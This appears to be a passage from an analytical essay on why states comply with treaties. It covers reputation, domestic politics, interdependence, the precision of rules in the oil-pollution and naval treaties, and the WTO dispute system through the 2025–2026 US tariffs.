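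Guzman's argument is weakest for problems that need everyone's help. Brewster points out that if a country misses its target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, shutting it out of future climate agreements would harm the climate more than the breach did. The other members might do better to offer it aid or an easier target, even if they no longer trust it.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues the opposite, that scholars underestimate the effect of reputation because they count only exclusion from later treaties. It says a violation can also make other states see the violator as a security threat. This is plausible when a state is caught building forbidden weapons, because the violation is closely related to the danger, but a missed emissions target gives other states little reason to rearm.

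Reputation seems most useful between partners who expect to make similar agreements again. It gives states no reason to avoid breaches that stay secret, and citing it is a poor substitute for knowing what a violator would lose. Brewster complains that Guzman offers no good way to estimate how much a state loses when its reputation suffers, which makes Guzman's claims about those losses hard to refute.

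### Who loses at home?

Domestic groups, as well as foreign governments, can punish a government for breaking a treaty. In *Why Comply?* (2005), Dai modelled a government that decides whether to comply while domestic groups decide whether to support it. In the model, compliance depends on how much electoral influence the groups have and how much they know about the government's conduct. She illustrated this with the European agreements on acid rain. An international institution can help without imposing any penalty, by giving voters the evidence they need to complain.

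But some groups lose when their government complies with a treaty. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, uses a working paper by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin to make this point, as a caution to those who think institutions work by mobilising supporters of compliance. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, drops the assumption that all voters benefit from a treaty and concludes that elections help compliance only under some conditions. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, argues that differences in electoral competition explain why some democracies keep world trade rules better than others.

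Interdependence can change whether a treaty's supporters or opponents win the domestic argument. When a government breaks a trade rule to protect its bolt manufacturers, the consumers who pay slightly more for bolts may never notice. But if the breach puts semiconductor exports at risk, a large industry has a reason to notice and lobby against it. Arms treaties usually have no such industry to defend them. Some companies make money when their government builds a forbidden missile, and few lose any unless other states have tied the treaty to trade.

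### When dependence favours the stronger party

So far the two countries have depended on each other equally. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Keohane and the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that unequal dependence is a source of power, because the side that needs the relationship less can threaten to end it. A state's power depends most on how much it would still suffer if the relationship ended and it had done what it could to adapt. A country that buys all its gas from one neighbour is in a much weaker position if it would need ten years to build alternatives than if it could switch suppliers within a month.

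Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that country A would lose 0.5 a round if trade were cut off, and country B would lose 3. If B cheats, A can match the breach and cut off trade too, which leaves B with −2 a round and lowers its threshold from 0.5 to about 0.29. If A cheats, B would have to lose 3 a round to take 0.5 from A, so it will probably just match the breach, leaving A's threshold at 0.5. If both governments have a *d* of 0.4, B will keep the treaty and A will break it.

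Dependence can also shape what a treaty says. Keohane warns that agreements which look voluntary may rest on earlier pressure. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and strengthened its control over Middle Eastern oil. This made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the postwar economy, and some of the British who accepted them did so with regret. High compliance with such an arrangement is better evidence of American power than of its members' belief that the rules were worth having.

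A state with leverage also doesn't have to use it to enforce a rule. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the modern version "weaponized interdependence". A state that controls the central points of a global network can cut off its opponents (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from whatever passes through (the "panopticon effect"). It might gather information to detect a breach and cut off supply to punish one, but it could just as easily do both to win concessions. Export controls on chips and rare earths have made this problem familiar.

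A threat holds B to a rule only if B can avoid the harm by complying. If A cuts off trade whatever B does, B's payoffs for cheating alone, for complying and for mutual cheating all fall by 3. The differences between them don't change, so the threshold returns to 0.5. B is much poorer but no more likely to comply. The same happens if A keeps adding demands, because B will eventually conclude that complying won't bring the trade back.

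Using the threat also gives B a reason to depend less on A. If B finds other suppliers and cuts its potential loss from 3 to 1, its threshold rises from about 0.29 to 0.4. This is often possible, though it can be expensive. Akimitsu finds that the refining of critical minerals is much more geographically concentrated than the reserves. Refining is concentrated because some countries built the plants, so others can build their own. The finding covers only minerals, and other chokepoints may be harder to get around. A state that plans to break a treaty has the strongest reason to reduce its dependence early, and others may see its new factories as ordinary industrial policy.

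Dependence supports a rule when the stronger state would also lose by breaking it, when the stronger state restores whatever it withheld once the breach ends, and when the weaker state can't find a replacement before the penalty hurts. If only the weaker state has anything to lose, the arrangement may still be stable, but it will bind only the weaker state. The parties also have to agree on what counts as a breach, because under a vague rule the state with more leverage can decide what the other has promised.

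## What does a precise rule do that a vague one does not?

In a reckless driving case, a judge decides what "reckless" means. Few treaties have such a judge, so each government usually interprets its own obligations, and a vague rule makes it easy to decide in its own favour. A precise rule makes that harder, but this helps only if somebody can detect a breach and respond to it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

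In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) distinguish three features of a treaty that are easy to confuse. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do, may do and must not do. Delegation is how far states have authorised a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. A treaty can be high on one and low on another. This table simplifies the paper's ratings to high and low.

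| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World trade rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

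These ratings don't depend on how much an agreement requires or how well states comply with it. Abbott and colleagues left both out of their definition so that researchers could test whether more legalised agreements work better. A precise rule can also require little. The whaling quotas were exact numbers, but they barely restricted whalers.

Lawyers call "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" a rule and "do not drive recklessly" a standard. Lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance what is unacceptable, while a standard leaves a court to decide afterwards, when it knows the facts. Standards can work very well where people trust the courts. Most areas of international relations have no court to apply a standard and no legislature to overturn a self-serving reading of one, so precision matters more in treaties than in domestic law.

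Governments also use precision to limit courts. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for exact definitions of each crime to give the court less discretion. For this reason, *The Concept of International Delegation* warns that precision can be a sign of both high legalisation and low delegation.

### How precision could raise compliance

The most direct effect of a precise rule is to remove excuses. The ABM Treaty required the two sides to put certain radars "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. According to Chayes and Chayes, some observers thought the lack of an American reaction encouraged Moscow to build its next radar, near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. If the treaty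 had specified 100 kilometres, the earlier radars would clearly have breached it.

A precise rule also makes it clear to officials what they have to do. A side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires its members to "provide for high labor standards". A labour ministry that wants to comply can't tell from this whether it needs ten more inspectors or a thousand. Officials can write an exact target straight into a regulation or a budget. This matters most for the governments the managerial school has in mind, which are willing to comply but disorganised.

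A precise rule can also make a breach easier to observe, because inspectors know what to look for. This works only if the rule concerns something they can see or measure.

Finally, precision helps the other parties agree that a breach has occurred, as long as they all use the same definition. In the 1980s, while the Reagan administration was developing missile defences in space, Congress insisted that it follow the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which barred both sides from testing "components" of such a system. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against detailed internal rules. It usually concluded that the item couldn't work as a component because of its low power or some other design feature, which outsiders might not be able to observe. The rules were precise, and Chayes and Chayes believe that the unit applied them conscientiously. But the government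 kept them secret, and it probably wouldn't have accepted similar assurances from Moscow.

Agreement on whether a state broke a rule matters because arguing about it takes time. In the earlier model of two trading countries, if the partner notices a breach in the first round but spends two more arguing about whether it was a breach, the smallest *d* that sustains compliance rises from 0.5 to 0.79, just as it would if the breach had stayed hidden for three rounds.

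The American legal scholar Thomas Franck, whose work Abbott and colleagues draw on, argued that precision, which he called determinacy, also makes a rule more legitimate and so gives it a stronger "compliance pull". This pull would matter even if nobody could punish a breach, but it is hard to separate from precision's other effects, because a rule that feels more binding is often also harder to evade.

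A precise rule does not always restrain people more than a vague one. Suppose drivers normally go 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40. Replacing that instruction with a limit of 55 would make the law clearer, but drivers would speed up.

### Two kinds of rules for oil tankers

The best evidence on these mechanisms comes from the oil pollution treaties that both schools cite. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares limits on what tankers could discharge with requirements for the equipment they carried. The comparison is unusually informative because both sets of rules applied to the same countries and the same industry over the same years. *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2007) reprints an abridged version of the article.

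After a tanker delivered its cargo, about 300 tons of oil typically remained on the walls of its tanks. Crews washed the tanks with seawater and filled some with more as ballast, then dumped the oily mixture at sea. The first treaty, in 1954, limited discharges within fifty miles of a coast to 100 parts of oil per million parts of water. In 1969 the parties replaced this with three limits. Within fifty miles of land, a discharge couldn't leave a visible trace. Farther out, a ship could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Its total discharge on a voyage couldn't exceed one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity, or 10 tons for a ship that carries 150,000.

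The equipment rules of 1973 and 1978 covered separate ballast tanks and crude oil washing, in which crews clean the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the separate tanks, and later ones needed both.

By the end of 1991, 94% of the large tankers in the first group had the required equipment, as did 98% in each of the two later groups. Compliance with the discharge limits was much worse. The independent shipping companies that ran two-thirds of the fleet released about thirty times the legal total, while oil companies' own tankers released three times the legal total.

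However, the discharge figures come from surveys that oil companies ran between 1972 and 1977 and then stopped, before the total limit took legal effect in 1978. In two later studies, the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that about 50% of tankers were breaking the total limit in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989. If those assumptions were roughly right, the gap in compliance between the two kinds of rules had narrowed a lot by the end of the 1980s.

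A gap in this direction is still surprising, because the equipment rules cost more to follow. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, put the cost of separate ballast tanks at $5 million for a new ship and $1,500 for each voyage. Careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil, but these savings went to whoever owned the cargo. Customers paid independent shippers for the oil they loaded, not the oil they delivered, so the shippers gained nothing by saving it. This explains why the oil companies did better than the independents, and it suggests that money rather than law caused much of the oil companies' improvement.

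The two sets of rules also relied on different people.

| Rule | Who could check it | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No visible trace near land | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detected it |
| 60 litres per mile further out | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state where the ship was registered |
| One fifteen-thousandth of capacity | Inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Courts of either state |
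| Required equipment | Builders, insurers, ship certifiers and inspectors in any port | Insurers and certifiers, by refusing papers; port states, by prosecuting or detaining the ship |

An oil industry official told Mitchell that there was no record of anyone using the total limit in a prosecution, though it should have been easy to enforce. Any tanker that arrived to load oil with completely clean tanks had almost certainly dumped too much. Courts did convict some ships under the other discharge limits, but from 1975 the average fine never exceeded $7,000. According to RISK4SEA's *App. 3*, a guide for port inspectors, the information sent to a ship's home state is often inadequate for a prosecution.

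A tanker owner who wanted to avoid the equipment rules needed the cooperation of a builder, an insurer and the private society that certifies ships, because the tanker couldn't trade without their papers. If owners had complied mainly from fear of punishment, some would probably have tested the rules first and complied after others were caught. Mitchell found no such pattern, and few states detained a ship.

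He also makes a good case that the treaty caused much of this compliance. Crude oil washing could pay for itself, so many owners might have adopted it anyway, but separate ballast tanks brought them no economic benefit. American pressure explains why other states agreed to the rule, but not fully why nearly every owner followed it. The United States bought less than 20% of the world's oil imports, so owners could have fitted the tanks only to the ships that served it.

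### Was it precision or easier checking?

Precision explains little of the difference between the two records. The limit on oil discharges, one fifteen-thousandth of a ship's capacity, was precise, but tankers broke it anyway. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes the stronger regime that the United States pushed for as having "no more specific rules" than the weaker one before it.

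The 1969 changes support the same conclusion. A pilot can see an oil slick but can't measure its concentration, so the new wording, "no visible trace", turned any sighting near land into evidence of a breach, even though it sounds vaguer than 100 parts per million. Arms control negotiators have similarly counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, because a satellite can't see inside one.

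Easier checking, too, is only part of the explanation. The equipment rules also gave port states a legal right to detain ships. The states that used this power, including the United States, did so only after the treaty took effect in 1983. Without the treaty, a detention would have seriously intruded on the rights of the ship's home country. The rules also replaced a choice captains faced on every voyage with one an owner made when ordering or refitting a ship. This left fewer chances to cheat just as checking and punishment improved, which makes the effects of these three changes even harder to tell apart.

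We also can't tell from this case how well a vague equipment rule would have worked, because the parties never tried one. If the treaty had required "suitable measures to limit pollution", a certifier would have had no clear reason to refuse a ship. Precision was probably necessary for the equipment rules to work, though it wasn't enough to make the discharge limits work.

A rule that is easy to check may be only loosely related to what the parties care about. Separate ballast tanks are useful because they keep oil out of the sea, but certifiers check only the tanks. Schuler (2025), in *V.Ships Norway Fined $2 Million for Illegal Oil Discharges from Tanker*, reports that a crew used a hose in 2022 to bypass the required equipment and discharge oily waste into the sea. The company learned of it because a junior crew member reported it. The waste was bilge water and similar residue rather than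 cargo oil, but crews can bypass other kinds of equipment too. Checkable rules can also be wasteful. Mitchell concedes that the equipment requirements may have cost more than they were worth.

### What precision costs

A precise rule also shows states how far they may go. Chayes and Chayes quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said that the point of a line in the law is that you may deliberately come as close to it as you can.

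The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. For cruisers, which are smaller and faster, it limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit the number of ships. All five navies went on to build cruisers close to both limits, much larger than the light cruisers of the First World War. The treaty may therefore have made cruisers bigger than they would otherwise have been, even when states complied with it. Some Japanese and Italian ships then exceeded the tonnage limit. Rival states couldn't weigh the ships, so having an exact limit was of limited help in proving the violations.

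Precise rules also encourage people to look for gaps, because a list of forbidden acts suggests that anything missing from it is allowed. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection in the Nixon years, government lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". The United States imposed no quota, though the producers might well have expected one if they had refused. Closing such gaps makes treaties longer. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests took up two or three pages, while the START agreement was the size of a telephone book. Only a small group of experts can understand such a long text or notice when someone is manipulating it.

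Technology can make an exact rule obsolete, or even harmful. In the 1960s Shell developed a method called load-on-top, in which a crew collects oily water in one tank, lets the oil rise, drains the water from below and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. This put much less oil into the sea, but the discharged water usually contained more than the 100 parts per million of oil that the rule allowed. A captain could therefore pollute less and still break the rule. The companies had another reason to want the rule changed in 1969, because complying with it would have forced them to buy expensive equipment. A treaty that defined an AI cluster by its number of chips would have the same problem as chips improved.

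When circumstances change, a government can reinterpret a vague commitment, but it has to keep, break or leave a precise one. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain each. It later demanded equality, failed to get it, and in December 1934 gave notice that it would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's ambitions in Asia had grown by then, and it might have abandoned a looser agreement too, but because the ratio was published, the government could not hide Japan's inferior position at home.

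States know about these drawbacks, which is one reason they often make treaties vague on purpose. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments often prefer less precise, less binding agreements. The ozone treaties suggest that a vague agreement can be a first step, since the 1985 convention set no cuts and the 1987 protocol set an exact schedule for them.

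### Keeping a precise rule usable

States can amend an outdated rule, but each one normally has to ratify the change. The 1969 discharge limits took nine years to come into force. When the parties met again in 1978, only three states had ratified the 1973 convention.

Some treaties therefore allow faster changes. The Montreal Protocol, for example, puts technical details in an annex that the parties can alter by vote. The International Civil Aviation Organization can set safety rules for air transport in a similar way. Such votes bind every member, though members can often opt out. The agreement that created the IMF instead lets one of the fund's own bodies interpret the text, which is how the fund settled whether it could attach conditions to its loans. Voting works best when the details really are technical. A government that fears for its security is unlikely to let its rivals vote on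 how many weapons it may have, and if it can opt out of the result, the vote doesn't restrain it.

Escape clauses deal with emergencies. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to suspend some rights in wartime or when another emergency threatens "the life of the nation", but a European court can review whether the state has stayed within the exception. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and no court reviews that decision. The drafters still meant the clause as a restraint, because without it states might have claimed a right to leave for any reason.

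The third remedy is to put a general standard beside the exact rule. The founders of the European Economic Community banned price-fixing between companies by name. They couldn't foresee every other scheme, so they also banned agreements that distorted competition and left the European Court to decide which ones did. Later oil pollution rules, as given in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium, take a similar approach. They require a device that stops a discharge automatically above 15 parts per million, and they also forbid adding chemicals "for the purpose of circumventing" the limits, so a crew can't make its discharge legal by treating the water so that the sensor misreads it.

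The general standard brings back some of the vagueness that the number was meant to remove. In Europe, a court could settle disputes over the standard and clarify it with each case. Without a court, the parties to a treaty have to judge for themselves whether a rival was evading the rule or just building something new, and the rival will usually have an innocent explanation.

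## What does the world trade system show?

Trade is the most favorable case for both explanations, because countries that trade heavily have a lot to lose from a quarrel and few treaty promises are as exact as a tariff promise. Governments made the first of these promises under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which became part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. In a 2026 speech, published by the WTO as *DDG Nordquist*, one of the organization's deputy heads pointed out that none of its 166 members has ever chosen to leave.

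### Exact ceilings, vague exceptions

Each WTO member has a long list of products with a maximum tariff for each. The maximum is the "bound" rate, and the tariff the member charges is the "applied" rate. A country that has bound its tariff on bicycles at 10% and charges 4% can raise it to 10% without breaking its promise, but 11% is a breach. The WTO publishes averages of both rates every year, according to Omnitrans' *WTO publishes the 2025 edition of World Tariff Profiles* (2026).

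Members also promise one another most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, which means a tariff offered to one member must be offered to all members. The country in the example can't charge its friends 4% and a rival 10%, unless an exception applies, such as the one for free trade agreements.

Breaches of these rules are easy to find, because the exporters who lose sales notice them and complain.

The exceptions are much less exact. A member may raise tariffs for a while if a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries, and it may act to protect its essential security interests. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that American governments have long thought each member can decide for itself when the security exception applies. The WTO's chief economist, quoted in Mail & Guardian's *WTO caught between flexibility and predictability, says chief economist* (2026), says countries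 increasingly use security arguments to justify measures against particular partners. A government that wants to exceed its tariff ceiling can therefore argue that one of these exceptions applies.

### From complaint to retaliation

A dispute starts when one WTO member asks another for consultations. If they haven't settled it within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel of experts to decide whether the other member broke the rules. The accused member can block the first request for a panel, but iG's *EUA barram pedido do Brasil contra tarifaço na OMC* (2026) explains that it can't block the second, because the panel then goes ahead unless the members reject it by consensus. Panel reports also take effect unless the members reject them by consensus. Under the old GATT, a single objection could block a report, so a government could veto a ruling against itself.

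Until 2019 either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three of them to hear a case. A government that lost then had a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than about 15 months. If it missed the deadline, the complainant could ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. An arbitrator could limit the retaliation to the harm the breach caused.

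WTO retaliation is meant to match continuing harm, and it doesn't make up for what exporters lost while the case was running. So a member can break the rules for a year or two and face no penalty if it stops just before the retaliation begins.

### The steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30% on a wide range of imported steel. He justified them as safeguards, under the exception for harmful surges of imports. The European Union (EU) asked for consultations two days after he adopted the tariffs. According to the WTO's case summary, *US*, seven other WTO members also complained: Brazil, China, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. The dates below come from the European Commission and the EU's statement in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard*.

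| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2002 | EU requests consultations |
| 20 March 2002 | Tariffs take effect |
| 7 May 2002 | EU requests a panel |
| 3 June 2002 | WTO members establish the panel |
| 11 July 2003 | Panel finds against the United States |
| 11 August 2003 | United States appeals |
| 10 November 2003 | Appellate Body finds against the United States |
| 4 December 2003 | United States ends the tariffs |
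| 10 December 2003 | WTO members adopt the rulings |

Both sides knew exactly how high the tariffs were, so they argued about whether the safeguard exception covered them. The panel found that the United States had not proved that rising imports harmed its steelmakers, and criticised it for exempting Canada and Mexico, as the Los Angeles Times' *Steel Tariffs Are Judged Illegal* reported. The Appellate Body upheld most of this. According to ASIL's *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*, it did not decide the general question of whether the United States had shown that imports caused the injury, because it had already found enough other violations.

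By then the EU had prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods. This was roughly what the steel tariffs had initially cost European steelmakers, and about 1.5% of the $150 billion of goods the United States sold to Europe each year. Recycling Today's *WTO Rules Against U.S. in Steel Tariffs* says the EU planned to act five days after the ruling became official. It could move this fast under a special rule that lets exporters offset their losses from a safeguard. PBS (2003) reported that Japan and South Korea were also considering retaliation.

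Bush ended the tariffs more than a year before they were due to expire, and six days before WTO members adopted the rulings. He said the tariffs had achieved their purpose. His trade representative, Robert Zoellick, said the industry had closed 4 million tons of inefficient capacity, and that companies had made $400 million in the first year of the tariffs after losing nearly $5 billion in the two years before (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*).

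According to a commentary in The Washington Times (2003), the European threat was the real reason Bush ended the steel tariffs. The commentary noted that 31 steel companies, with a third of the country's capacity, were still trying to get out of bankruptcy, and that the industry expected to lose another 30,000 jobs. Ending the tariffs also upset Bush's re-election strategy in the steel-producing states, according to a news report in The Washington Times (2003).

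The timing is the best evidence for the commentary's view. Zoellick's figures might explain why Bush thought he could end the tariffs early, but not why he did it in the week before the deadline. However, American companies that bought steel had also been lobbying against the tariffs, which raised the price of their materials. Bush might have given in to them a few months later even without the threat of retaliation. The two pressures were connected, since the steel users cited the coming retaliation as one of their reasons for opposing the tariffs.

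The effects of the ruling and the threat are also hard to separate. The ruling made a $2.2 billion tariff a lawful response. Without it, the same tariff would have hurt American exporters just as much, but the United States could have treated it as a new attack and retaliated.

American steelmakers had more than 20 months of protection, and the United States never faced the threatened retaliation. In terms of the earlier model of repeated trade, the United States gained from cheating for many rounds and resumed complying just before the first round of punishment. The threat probably shortened the breach but didn't prevent it.

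### How often do members comply?

Complainants in WTO disputes nearly always win. In *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, Kucik compiled 25 years of data and found that the accused member lost 92% of the time on average. The United States lost 89% of its cases. Governments seldom spend years litigating a weak complaint, so these figures don't mean that members usually break the rules.

Members' responses to losing a dispute are harder to measure. Yildirim (2019), in *Dispute settlement compliance dataset (DISCOD)*, tracked more than 150 measures that members enacted in response to adverse rulings between 1995 and 2016. This suggests that members do not usually defy rulings openly, but a government can pass a new law that does less than the ruling requires.

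China's record is similarly ambiguous. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts 34 separate matters in which other members brought cases against China. China settled 15 of them and implemented rulings in 12 more, while six were still in litigation and one had lapsed. By this count, China had not openly refused to carry out any ruling. But a complainant may settle for less than the rules entitle it to, and the book warns that the system has loopholes that every member can use.

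Delays can be very long. In 2006 a panel found against the EU over its slow approval of genetically modified crops. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) shows that the EU was still reporting on its progress twenty years later. An EU committee had just voted on two kinds of soybean and one of maize, and each vote had ended in "no opinion". Developing countries have defied rulings as well. United States Studies Centre's *What is the future for the World Trade Organization* names India and Indonesia among the members that have undermined the rules, partly by failing to comply.

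The difference is partly due to who has to act. *Implementing the Agreement* (2009) treats compliance with a ruling as a domestic political decision that depends on who would win or lose and on which institution has to make the change. Bush could lift the steel tariffs himself, but a president who needs Congress to rewrite a tax law may fail to comply even if he wants to.

WTO members have received permission to retaliate in only a small minority of the several hundred disputes since 1995, and some of them never used it. The amounts allowed can be tiny. In late 2025, seven years after the United States imposed duties on Spanish olives, the EU got permission to retaliate by up to $13.64 million a year, according to the WTO. The United States argued that even this should apply only to its trade with Spain.

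Retaliation may be useless for a small economy. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. An arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, but it bought so little from the United States that higher tariffs would mostly have hurt its own shoppers. In 2013 the WTO allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights instead. It did not use that power for years, while the United States kept its restrictions.

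Large economies also bring most of the complaints. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) lists 124 complaints by the United States and 114 by the EU, followed by Brazil, India and Mexico. Antigua may be able to work out from a precise rule exactly what it is owed, but the rule doesn't give it anything to withhold from a larger economy that fails to comply.

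### Rulings without force

Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear an appeal. New appointments need consensus, and the United States has blocked them, arguing that the body exceeded its mandate. Kucik's data partly support this complaint. The body cited earlier rulings more than 5,000 times in its first 80 reports, and in 10% of cases it went further than its own precedents. But the United States lost about as often as everyone else, which suggests that the judges were not biased against it.

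A group of 130 WTO members keeps proposing to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the proposal for the hundredth time (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, even though nobody can hear it. The ruling then never takes effect, and the complainant can't get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year. At a meeting in February 2026, the United States appealed a ruling against its clean energy tax credits and also blocked the appointment of judges who could have heard the appeal (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

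Some WTO members set up their own appeals system in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. Cambodia became the 62nd participant in September 2026, and the group covers more than 60% of world trade, according to McLoone (2026), in *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. Arbitrators had decided only two appeals under the arrangement when the WTO published *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* earlier that year. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that the arrangement is valuable mainly because the members' promise lets a panel's ruling stand. The United States, China's most important opponent in trade disputes, hasn't joined.

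Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, thinks WTO members now find it extremely difficult to enforce their rights. Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's head, disagrees and calls it a myth that the system isn't functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), which counts 55 new cases despite the paralysis.

WTO members have brought 22 cases in about two years, or about 11 a year. In the WTO's first twelve years they brought 351, or about 29 a year. Some governments may no longer think a case is worth bringing. That is a more likely explanation than members breaking fewer rules, because the recent period includes the American tariffs of 2025.

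### The American tariffs since 2025

Before April 2025 the United States had an average MFN tariff of 3.3%, compared with 5% in the EU and 7.5% in China, according to *The World Trade Organization at a Crossroads*. That month President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the country's trading partners. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the general tariffs he had imposed without Congress. His administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States penalise foreign practices it considers unfair without asking the WTO first.

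Brazil's complaint against US tariffs became a test of what the WTO's dispute system can still do. In July 2026 the United States imposed an extra 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing complaints that included digital trade and deforestation, and another 12.5% over forced labour in supply chains. Brazil complained to the WTO on 27 July. Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026) reports Brazil's argument that the tariffs break the MFN rule and exceed US tariff ceilings. Consultations failed in September, and on 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel.

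Brazil can request a panel again on 17 December, and the panel should then go ahead. The tariffs will stay in force while the panel works. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) reports an estimate by Brazil's trade ministry, based on 2024 trade, that the new tariffs cover $9.3 billion of the country's $40.4 billion in exports to the United States. More than half of the exports were left out, including coffee, meat, orange juice and aircraft. American buyers would probably struggle to replace some of these goods quickly. If that is why they were left out, dependence on Brazil restrained the United States more than its legal promises did.

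China and Canada raised tariffs on American goods in 2025, but the G20 countries as a group mostly did not retaliate, according to Omnitrans' *WTO reports customs tariff surge on US$2,599 billion of G20 merchandise imports*. Their restraint was good for trade, but it does not fit well with the theory that injured partners punish a breach. Many of these countries could not easily find other buyers for what they sell to the United States, and some also rely on it for their defence, so retaliation could have hurt them more than it hurt the Americans.

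### Do members still keep their promises to one another?

The WTO doesn't keep a count of broken tariff commitments, so any answer depends on indirect figures, such as the share of world trade that takes place on MFN terms. That share was 80% in 2024 and about 72% by early 2026, according to a WTO text on eTrade for all. The text attributes the fall both to new tariffs and to wider use of preferential agreements. The rules allow these agreements, so breaches can explain only part of the fall.

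The other figure is the share of world imports affected by tariffs and similar restrictions introduced since 2009 and still in force. WAM's *Imports worldwide worth USD 2,640 bn affected primarily by tariff* (2025) reported that it rose from 12.6% to 19.7% in the year to October 2025. By 30 June 2026 it had reached 21.3%, or $5.4 trillion of trade, the highest level the WTO (2026) has recorded. Some of these restrictions are legal too. A country that raises its tariff on bicycles from 4% to 10% adds to the total without breaking its promise.

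The timing of these changes suggests that low tariffs didn't depend on binding appeals. The Appellate Body stopped working at the end of 2019, yet more than four-fifths of goods trade was still on MFN terms in early 2025, according to the WTO's *News articles and Blog posts*. The large changes came after the United States raised its tariffs. Tariffs also fell a long way during the GATT decades, even though the losing side could veto a ruling and members hardly ever used formal retaliation.

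But many members still face a binding ruling if they break a promise to one another, because panels kept working and the interim appeals arrangement covers most of world trade. The United States may also have both blocked the judges and raised tariffs because it believed the rules no longer served it. And five years may be too short for a weaker court to change what governments do.

The MFN figure may also make the system look healthier than it is. Suppose a fifth of all trade faces a new discriminatory tariff and falls by half. Out of an original 100 units, 80 are unaffected and 10 remain under the tariff, so 89% of the remaining trade still takes place on equal terms. A tariff high enough to stop trade altogether would not lower the figure at all. This is a real concern because American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025. The figure also doesn't show whether countries keep their tariffs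 within the ceilings they agreed to. A country that raised its tariff above the bound rate for everyone would break its promise, but its imports would still count as trade on MFN terms.

Strong trade growth is also weak evidence that governments are keeping the rules, because an investment boom can raise trade whether or not they are. The WTO raised its forecast for growth in goods trade in 2026 from 1.9% to 3.9%, but goods used for AI, such as chips and processors, accounted for 47% of the growth in value in the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026).

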